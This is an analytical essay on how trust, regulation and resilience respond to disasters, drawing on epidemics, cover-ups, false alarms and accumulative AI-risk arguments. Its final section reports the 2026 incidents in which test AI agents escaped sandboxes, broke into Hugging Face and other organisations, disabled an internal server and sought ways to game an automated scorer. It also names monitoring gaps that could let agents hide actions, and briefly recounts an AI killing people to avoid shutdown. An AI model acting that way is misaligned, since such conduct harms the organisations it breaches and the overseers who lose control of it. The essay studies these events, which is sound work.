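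Other epidemics had different effects. The table also includes research on Ebola by Matthias Flückiger and colleagues, and two studies of COVID-19, one by Damien Bol and colleagues and the other titled *Trusting Others During a Pandemic*.

| Epidemic | Trust in other people | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–19 | Fell | No clear change |
| 47 epidemics since 1970 | No clear change | Fell |
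| Ebola in West Africa, 2013–16 | No strong effect | Rose, especially where the government responded well |
| COVID-19 | Hardly changed | Rose by about 2% with lockdowns in 15 European countries |

We can learn little from the 1918 entry for trust in government, because the survey measured descendants' trust in the American government, not in the one that had failed their ancestors. The rest of that column suggests that a government's performance matters a great deal. Guido Alfani, who worked on the 1918 study, says in Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu* that a strong response could even increase solidarity, though he calls this highly hypothetical.

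AI setbacks may affect trust differently from epidemics. In 1918 the Red Cross in rural Kentucky reported that people were starving because their healthy neighbours were too afraid of infection to go near them. A blackout caused by AI wouldn't give neighbours that reason to avoid each other. People might also blame the AI's developer rather than the government, whereas no company made the 1918 virus. But AI can damage trust in a way that a virus can't, because anyone could use it to fake a recording of a minister admitting guilt for the blackout, and the minister could dismiss a real recording as fake. The effects on trust therefore probably differ in size between epidemics and AI setbacks, though a competent response may be important in both.

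### What cover-ups do

The 1918 study offers some evidence that censorship does not always reduce trust. Each additional death per thousand lowered trust by 2.2 points in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, but by only 0.9 points in countries that had fought, where governments had censored the news. Aassve and colleagues suggest that people in neutral countries lost more trust because they could see how bad the pandemic was. They still think that open and accurate information might limit lasting damage, but they could not test this.

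Officials may therefore have a reason to hide a mistake. Suppose admitting it lowers public trust by 10 points, while hiding it lowers trust by 40 points if the secret comes out and not at all if it doesn't. An official who cares only about trust will hide the mistake if the chance of discovery is below 25%. But if officials hid the cause of the blackout, the forty other utilities would keep running the same faulty software without knowing it.

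When people discover a cover-up, the harm can spread well beyond its original victims. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what disease they had. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found that after the press exposed the study, older black men saw doctors less often and died sooner, especially if they lived near Tuskegee. They estimated that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half.

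In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so it covered up the accident by blaming tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, because the convention provides for no routine inspections. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk.

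But concealment does not always prevent cooperation. Moscow's delay in reporting Chernobyl gave other governments a reason to demand a duty to report accidents. In December 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles. Because they still distrusted each other, the treaty let each side inspect the other's bases rather than rely on promises.

### False alarms

Officials can also lose trust by giving honest warnings of disasters that never happen. Many tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether people stop listening to them. The study compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado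 were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

Issuing fewer tornado warnings reduces false alarms, but forecasters then miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing either more or fewer warnings.

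Tornadoes killed hundreds of Americans in 2011. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings had been false, and the forecaster James Spann says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that he has no doubt this led to deaths. But studies of how individuals respond to false alarms have had mixed results. People may stay willing to act if they understand why an alarm was false or see it as useful practice.

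Public health officials may face the same problem. The 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many of them had feared. Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012) surveyed 602 Swiss people in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. They write in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* that the pandemic left the public mistrustful of how authorities manage outbreaks.

People who test AI systems can expect many false alarms, because the most dangerous models are probably rare. Suppose they test 100 models, two of which are dangerous. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about 84% of its alarms will be false. That is worse than Birmingham's record, even though the test is fairly good.

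Some AI warnings already look like false alarms to critics. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Developers did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. Neither warning predicted a disaster by a particular date, but people who remember them may take the next one less seriously.

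A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, but a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years can look wrong for most of that time and still be right. If developers fix a fault because of a warning, the fault causes no harm, so the warning looks false. The near-miss experiments suggest that many people would see the harmless outcome as evidence of safety.

Repeated warnings don't seem to have made Americans less worried about AI so far. The share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew figures in IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*. But people can be worried and still ignore a warning. Testers could make this less likely by giving probabilities instead of a simple alarm, and by explaining afterwards why no harm occurred.

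### When distrust leads to stricter rules

Crises can also raise support for a government. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls jumped from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% two weeks later, and took about two years to fall back. A government with that much support after an AI disaster could quickly pass strict rules for developers or start a crash programme to build stronger AI.

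Distrust of an industry can also lead to restraint. IPS Journal points out that banks faced demands for tighter regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, and that public opposition led Germany to close its nuclear power plants after Fukushima. But the public does not always distrust the most dangerous things. By 2014 only 37% of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe, compared with roughly 88% of scientists in one survey.

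Distrust of AI companies is now widespread. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86% said developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 9% were against it. In Britain, 59% of people view AI companies unfavourably, compared with 50% for big technology companies in general, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

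The AI agent attacks of 2026, some of which developers disclosed late, may have changed these opinions only slightly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the rise is small enough to be chance. Both questions are about harm, so they measure trust only indirectly.

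Trust may have fallen further among young people. According to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all in AI rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

Many Americans also doubt the institutions that would make the rules. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Another poll that month, published in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), found that 58% of registered voters wanted more federal regulation of AI but 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. These voters might support a new law and then doubt the agency that enforces it. An independent expert body might do better. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 that unwire.hk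 also describes, 36% wanted such a body to regulate AI and 40% preferred the federal government.

Most Americans want to slow AI down but also think the country must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Distrust of companies may therefore lead lawmakers to pass rules that they abandon once China seems to be catching up.

### How trust recovered after the Cutter incident

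On 12 April 1955 American officials licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, hours after researchers announced that it had worked in a very large trial. Within two weeks, doctors reported paralysis in children who had just received it. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian manufacturer, had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. Its vaccine paralysed about 200 people, including some who caught the virus from vaccinated children, and killed ten.

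In 1954 Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the National Institutes of Health, found live virus in some of Cutter's samples, but her superiors did not act on this. Once children fell ill, however, officials acted quickly and publicly. They traced the first cases to Cutter within days, and the company withdrew its vaccine on 27 April 1955. In May the surgeon general suspended the whole programme while inspectors checked every manufacturer. The government then required stricter safety tests and set up a larger, separate division to regulate vaccines.

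Many parents hesitated, but vaccination resumed. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. Parents dreaded polio and could see it disappearing, so they had good reason to accept the vaccine again. Officials could also point to one manufacturer and explain what it had done wrong.

Federal officials at the time of the Cutter incident had much more public trust than their successors would have today. In 1958, 73% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, compared with about 20% in recent years. So the incident is better evidence that a trusted government can recover from a serious mistake than that a distrusted one can.

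After an AI disaster, a regulator could copy much of the 1955 response to faulty polio vaccine by suspending the product, tracing the fault, publishing the findings and making the tests stricter. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The regulator would also find it harder to show the public that the new rules were working, because no AI statistic would fall as plainly as the number of polio cases did. It could publish the number of serious faults that outside testers find and developers repair, but a rise might look like failure even if it came from better testing.

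## How repeated damage weakens the capacity to survive the next shock

Parents went back to the polio vaccine partly because no second bad batch followed the Cutter incident. Suppose instead that another AI failure cuts off the power eight months after the nine-day blackout. The utilities have used up their spare transformers, several of their best engineers have resigned, and many people no longer trust official advice. A fault that would have caused two days of disruption in an ordinary year could do much more harm.

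In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a long series of smaller AI disasters could end in a final catastrophe. According to her accumulative hypothesis, small disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until an event it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. She finds the same assumption in Ord, who uses "catastrophe" only for "a single decisive event" and excludes events that are terrible only when added together.

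The two views overlap, since an accumulative collapse also has a final moment, and Ord's risk factors already allow for gradual damage that makes the last event more likely. Kasirzadeh's more distinctive claim is that neither the last event nor any of the AI systems involved has to be exceptional. If she is right, a setback contributes to the eventual collapse even if people respond to it sensibly.

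### From a local fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh bases her argument on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She describes four stages:

- Perturbation: something small goes wrong.
- Propagation: the effects travel along existing connections.
- Cascade: each failure overloads or misleads other parts, so the damage grows as it spreads.
- Critical transition: the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass shattering under slowly rising pressure.

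The North American blackout of August 2003 shows how far a real failure can go through these stages. Power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and a software bug that had silenced the alarms in a control room made the failure worse. Electricity moved to other lines, which overloaded and switched off in turn, and within hours about 50 million people had no power. Engineers restored most of the supply within a few days. The first three stages are well documented, but the hypothesis also requires the fourth stage to occur and be permanent.

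Kasirzadeh applies the stages to three systems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, the gains go mainly to people who can afford to adapt, and automated trading spreads shocks between markets. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments watch them more closely. In the military, AI changes what governments spend money on and how their rivals see them.

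A failure could pass through all three. Suppose a trading program misprices government bonds. Banks that hold the bonds stop lending, and companies lay off staff. Voters then elect a government that blames a foreign rival and moves money from retraining to weapons. The critical transition would come if the two countries then stopped cooperating on AI safety and could not start again.

### The perfect storm of 2040

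Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI agents run much of daily life, and five problems have been growing for years: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic instability and rights violations. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

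The table separates the links that have some evidence from those that Kasirzadeh assumes for the sake of the story.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake media make rational public debate nearly impossible | Partly supported | Convincing fakes exist, but nobody has shown an effect this large |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Partly supported | In 2022 researchers reported that a drug-discovery model could design toxic molecules, but these were chemicals, and designing a weapon is easier than making one |
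| Surveillance spreads and silences people | Supported in some countries | Greek opposition politicians and Polish activists were spyware targets, and a study in Uganda and Zimbabwe found that surveillance discouraged free expression |
| Automation eliminates nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of wealth | Stipulated | Kasirzadeh does not derive either figure |
| An attack blacks out three continents | Stipulated | The 2015 attack in Ukraine was far smaller and lasted only hours |
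| The blackouts crash the world economy | Stipulated | Banking crises have spread worldwide, but no blackout has started one |
| The blackouts cause widespread unrest | Mixed evidence | New Yorkers looted shops in the blackout of 1977 but stayed mostly calm in 2003 |
| Domestic crises turn into larger wars | Stipulated | This depends on decisions that the scenario does not explain |
| Civilisation never recovers | Stipulated | No modern collapse has been global |

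The evidence is strongest for the conditions before the attack and weakest for what follows. If each of the last five links had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of a final catastrophe would be about 3%, even in a world that already had all the problems of 2040. The 50% figure is invented. The hypothesis also doesn't depend on this one route, since a collapse could start with a pandemic or a bank failure instead.

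The New York blackouts of 1977 and 2003 give Kasirzadeh's main idea some support. In 1977 the city was close to bankruptcy and many young people had no work. By 2003 it was much richer and safer. A similar shock did more harm when the city was weaker, although the 1977 blackout also began at night, which made looting easier.

Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to test the hypothesis with computer simulations, and she sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive view. That may be fair, but both views are speculative, and weaknesses in the decisive view are not evidence for the hypothesis.

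Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People in her scenario watch society decline without organising to stop it, but in the past people have often resisted. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so they might not all become fragile at the same time.

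The objection is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance. But she doesn't explain why such corrections would keep failing. Jedlička does not expect resistance to be peaceful. He imagines a conflict between a bloc of people whose jobs depend on AI and another whose jobs it has taken, which could bring restraint or do further damage.

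### A more modest version

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen need fewer assumptions, because in their account AI only has to leave people less able to deal with other dangers, not cause the collapse itself. For instance, recommendation systems on social media can increase political polarisation, and a polarised legislature finds it harder to pass laws about long-term risks. Misinformation matters most for pandemics and climate change, where the outcome depends on what millions of people do. It could also weaken the response to an asteroid, although it would not make one more likely to head towards the Earth.

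Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that an arms race would take money and attention from institutions that have little to spare. They cite Ord's point that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. This version of the argument is easier to believe than the storm of 2040, but they don't estimate how much difference any of these effects would make.

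A final catastrophe can happen without a collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn of a permanent surveillance state, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people slowly losing their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. In such cases, a visible breakdown might even help by making people notice what is happening.

### When shocks arrive faster than recovery

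A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a series of equal shocks could break a society that easily survives the first. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity, which stand for its engineers, spare parts, savings and trust. Each shock removes 25 points. Before the next shock, the society regains a fixed share of everything it has lost so far. If it falls below 40 points, it can no longer repair itself.

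If the society regains 20% of its losses after each shock, the first shock takes it to 75 points and it recovers to 80. The second takes it to 55, and it recovers to 64. The third takes it to 39, and it breaks. The table shows the results for other recovery rates.

| Share of losses regained before the next shock | After shock 1 | After shock 2 | After shock 3 | After shock 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
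| 20% | 75 | 55 | 39 | – | Breaks at the third shock |
| 30% | 75 | 58 | 45 | 37 | Breaks at the fourth shock |
| 40% | 75 | 60 | 51 | 46 | Breaks at the seventh shock |
| 50% | 75 | 63 | 56 | 53 | Never falls below 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 69 | 67 | 67 | Never falls below 66 |

If the shocks continue indefinitely, the total loss just after each one approaches 25 / r, where r is the share of the accumulated loss regained before the next shock. The society breaks if that limit exceeds 60 points, so it survives only if r is at least about 42%. Longer gaps between shocks and faster repairs both raise r.

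The danger is hard to see early on. A society that regains 40% of its losses has 60 points after two shocks, and one that regains 50% has 63, yet only the first eventually breaks. Investigators who looked only at the last shock would find nothing unusual about it.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a similar problem in banking. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. If AI risk builds up in the same way, people may get no useful warning shot before it reaches the threshold for catastrophe.

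Vredenburgh adds that officials who judge each new AI system separately may approve all of them, because each adds very little risk, even if they would reject the whole set. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Regulators could similarly test hospitals and power companies by asking them to work for a day without their AI systems.

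The share of its losses that the society regains can also change from one shock to the next. If it regains 50% the first time, but that share drops by five percentage points after every recovery because it keeps losing engineers, it breaks at the sixth shock. If it regains only 30% the first time but learns enough to add ten percentage points after each recovery, its capacity never falls below 49.

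*Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* reports that forests regrow faster where disturbances have been more frequent, while other studies treat slower recovery as a sign that an ecosystem is losing resilience. The frequently disturbed forests had centuries or more to adapt to storms, droughts and ancient farming. AI setbacks a few years apart would leave much less time to adapt.

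### When one disaster removes the protection against another

A society can also become fragile by depending on a protection that people have to maintain. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which governments cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases continue to build up. The particles fall out within about five years, so they must be continually replaced. If a pandemic or a nuclear war makes that impossible, the warming they had held back returns at around 2°C a decade, about ten times the rate of warming in 2013.

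Survivors of the first catastrophe might be able to farm by hand without fuel or fertiliser. But with temperatures rising so fast, they might not know which crops would grow from one year to the next. Ord's objection to arguments that require two disasters is weaker here because the first disaster causes the second.

Baum and colleagues could not rule out extinction, but they describe their account as exploratory. They also think the first disaster would have to be enormous. If many countries shared the cooling programme, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped it, because both left major countries with working industries. If only one region ran the programme and then collapsed, others could take over and phase it out slowly.

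AI could create the same kind of dependence. A utility might dismiss its human grid operators and rely on an AI system in a distant data centre. If a disaster then destroyed the data centre, the utility would have no operators to keep the power on. It could reduce this risk by using two independent systems and keeping some human operators trained.

### Recovery from very large losses

The strongest historical evidence against the accumulative hypothesis is how much damage societies have survived. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. *A Simulation of the Resilience of Cultural Diversity* (2020) cites an estimate of more than half in urban areas. Governments, farms and universities carried on. Plague kept returning, and England's population took more than two centuries to recover. After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan passed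 their pre-war output by about the mid-1950s, with American help.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, during the Spanish conquest, and further major epidemics followed in 1545 and 1576. Estimates vary widely, but many historians think the population fell by 80% or more within a century. Millions of descendants are alive today, but the Aztec state never returned and Spain ruled for three hundred years. Repeated shocks were especially destructive there because a conqueror took advantage of each one. If AI disasters weakened humanity, a small group with powerful AI, or the AI itself, might take advantage in the same way.

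Kasirzadeh argues that today's civilisations are so interconnected that a collapse could spread everywhere, in reply to the historical objection that earlier civilisations collapsed separately. She points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) supports the general idea that societies are in more danger when their populations rise and fall together, because fewer neighbours can then help.

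But connections also let countries help each other, as when shared genetic data was used to develop the COVID-19 vaccines, and world output had passed its 2019 level by the end of 2021. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but it doesn't show that every country will fail to recover. A better argument for permanent collapse would identify something survivors could not replace. In the model from *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), how fast a civilisation uses up its resources has one of the largest effects on how well it lasts, while the share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect.

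### Damage that makes people stronger

Earlier disasters may also make people more resilient. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this over the long term in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, the opposite of what the accumulative hypothesis suggests. But populations that disappeared early may be harder to find in the archaeological record, which could make the survivors look typical.

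Researchers can also overcount collapses. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, warn that people tend to link climate changes with social upheavals because the two seem to coincide. They found that people kept using a remote upland site in the north of Ireland throughout the climate swings of the last thousand years. This is only one site, but it was a place people might have been expected to abandon.

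Resilience takes time to build. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch built the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers, and completed the last major part in 1997. Floods that severe are rare enough to make a 44-year project worthwhile, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Measures that work against many kinds of failure, such as spare electrical transformers and trained operators, would therefore be safer than defences designed for the last AI system that failed.

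Spending on such measures is most valuable close to the threshold. In the earlier table, raising recovery from 40% to 50% prevents collapse, while raising it from 20% to 30% only delays it by one shock. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* suggests that resilience spending could have disproportionate benefits near the point where a civilisation changes from one pattern to another. Governments would have to spend the money before they were sure they needed to, and Nohrstedt and colleagues found no sign that worse natural disasters made them do more.

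### Could the damage slow AI itself?

A setback might also reduce existential risk by disrupting AI development, even if nobody chose to slow it. Developers depend on a few suppliers. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A financial crash could also cut off investment in AI developers. Something like this happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when disappointed funders withdrew and AI research slowed for years.

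Most setbacks would probably cause only a short delay to AI development. In 2011 floods in Thailand stopped factories that made about two-fifths of the world's hard drives. Prices rose sharply, but production largely recovered within a year. The COVID-19 pandemic did not visibly hold AI back either. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, and DeepMind announced a breakthrough in predicting protein structures that November. After a blackout, developers would still have their trained models and most of their chips. If electricity remained scarce, governments might give AI companies priority over other users.

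A longer delay would help only if people used it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accounts for ten percentage points of existential risk, and a delay gives safety researchers enough time to reduce that to eight. If the damage that caused the delay also left society a quarter worse at controlling AI when it arrived, the risk would return to ten points. Weaker institutions could thus easily cancel the benefit of extra time. The researchers might also lose their funding before the AI companies did.

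A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for years, but it might also bring two nuclear powers into direct conflict. So the events most capable of stopping AI are likely to raise other existential risks the most. No one could safely arrange a smaller disaster either. Vredenburgh points out that an accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban on dangerous AI without threatening humanity's survival. She also argues that a regulator who weakened safety rules in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others.

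## What followed the AI agent attacks of 2026

In 2026, AI developers accidentally caused several small disasters. During tests, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. The attacks did little damage, but they were public and clearly the work of AI, and they frightened many people in the industry. Nobody should cause a disaster deliberately to see how people respond, but the months after these accidents are the best real test so far of whether a setback brings restraint, racing, desperate gambles or distrust.

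### What happened and how it came to light

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got out, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to contact each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

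Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge them. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the others obtained limited private data, but the attack did not improve their scores.

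Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had noticed only on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research systems. Attribution was quick and undisputed, but it depended on OpenAI's records and its decision to publish.

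OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, security staff repaired an internal server that agents had disabled, and testing resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. They fixed the visible problem but left the fault in place, as in the near-miss version of the blackout. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

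OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Models from Meta and Google also breached outside organisations during tests, and an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Much of this would probably have stayed hidden if nobody had gone looking after July.

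OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get". The description seems right for people who work in AI, but the public was already worried, and the polls moved only slightly.

### The pauses and the releases

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also moved resources to safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

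OpenAI said it took these measures because of both the attack and its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might be capable of critically dangerous hacking. The company would probably have tightened its security before releasing such a model even if nothing had gone wrong in July, though it might not have stopped training. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to escape its test environment and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, apparently on the same day. In July OpenAI had not detected the intrusions until eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, so its monitoring seems to have improved a great deal, but its containment had not improved enough to prevent the September escape.

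The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. After July the company had kept a few connections between its training systems and the outside world, for purposes such as recording data and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, but without live internet access.

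The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a fifth of the four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and neither stopped all of the company's work. The ban on internet access during training has lasted longer and was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further requirements, including "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. But OpenAI can lift the ban whenever it likes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company has said it will do so once its safeguards are good enough, but hasn't explained what would count as good enough.

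OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November statement, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time. The decision to shelve it is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI had a product to sell and its competitors were still selling theirs.

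Those competitors went ahead with new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Anthropic had also paused some work. It stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own hacking tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had resumed most of this work by the end of August.

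Anthropic's largest slowdown of the year came before any of the attacks. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing faulty environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. So a developer can slow down because of problems it finds in its own systems, without a public disaster. But Anthropic admits that this work largely overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where its July incidents happened.

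### The letter, the essay and the outside investigators

In August some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for companies to coordinate the speed of AI development. Anthropic distinguishes such coordination from what a company can do alone, such as delaying a model to fix a fault. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

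On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman said he agreed and promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

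The commitment was the part of the plan that would disadvantage a company least if its rivals did nothing. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause seven months earlier because it did not want to stop alone, and the attacks do not seem to have changed that reasoning. They did make the heads of competing companies willing to say publicly that they would like to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, what firms believe about their rivals can decide whether they race. But public agreement is weak evidence of what a company would do, because a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing.

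The promise about evaluators led to action within weeks. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic's employees may tell METR's staff most things, but not how its models are designed. OpenAI said the same month that it had tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood.

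Investigators who enter by invitation have to accept conditions. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine in the Hugging Face case, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. METR acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its wording, although it stands by its conclusions.

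METR has since called for fuller investigations that would also examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, The Decoder reports. Such investigations could take months. In October METR and Redwood disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times. Nobody outside an AI company seems to have a right comparable to the legal right of air accident investigators in most countries to examine the wreckage.

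### Three dismissals

Early in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they worry that it may go back on a recent safety commitment, which it denies (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

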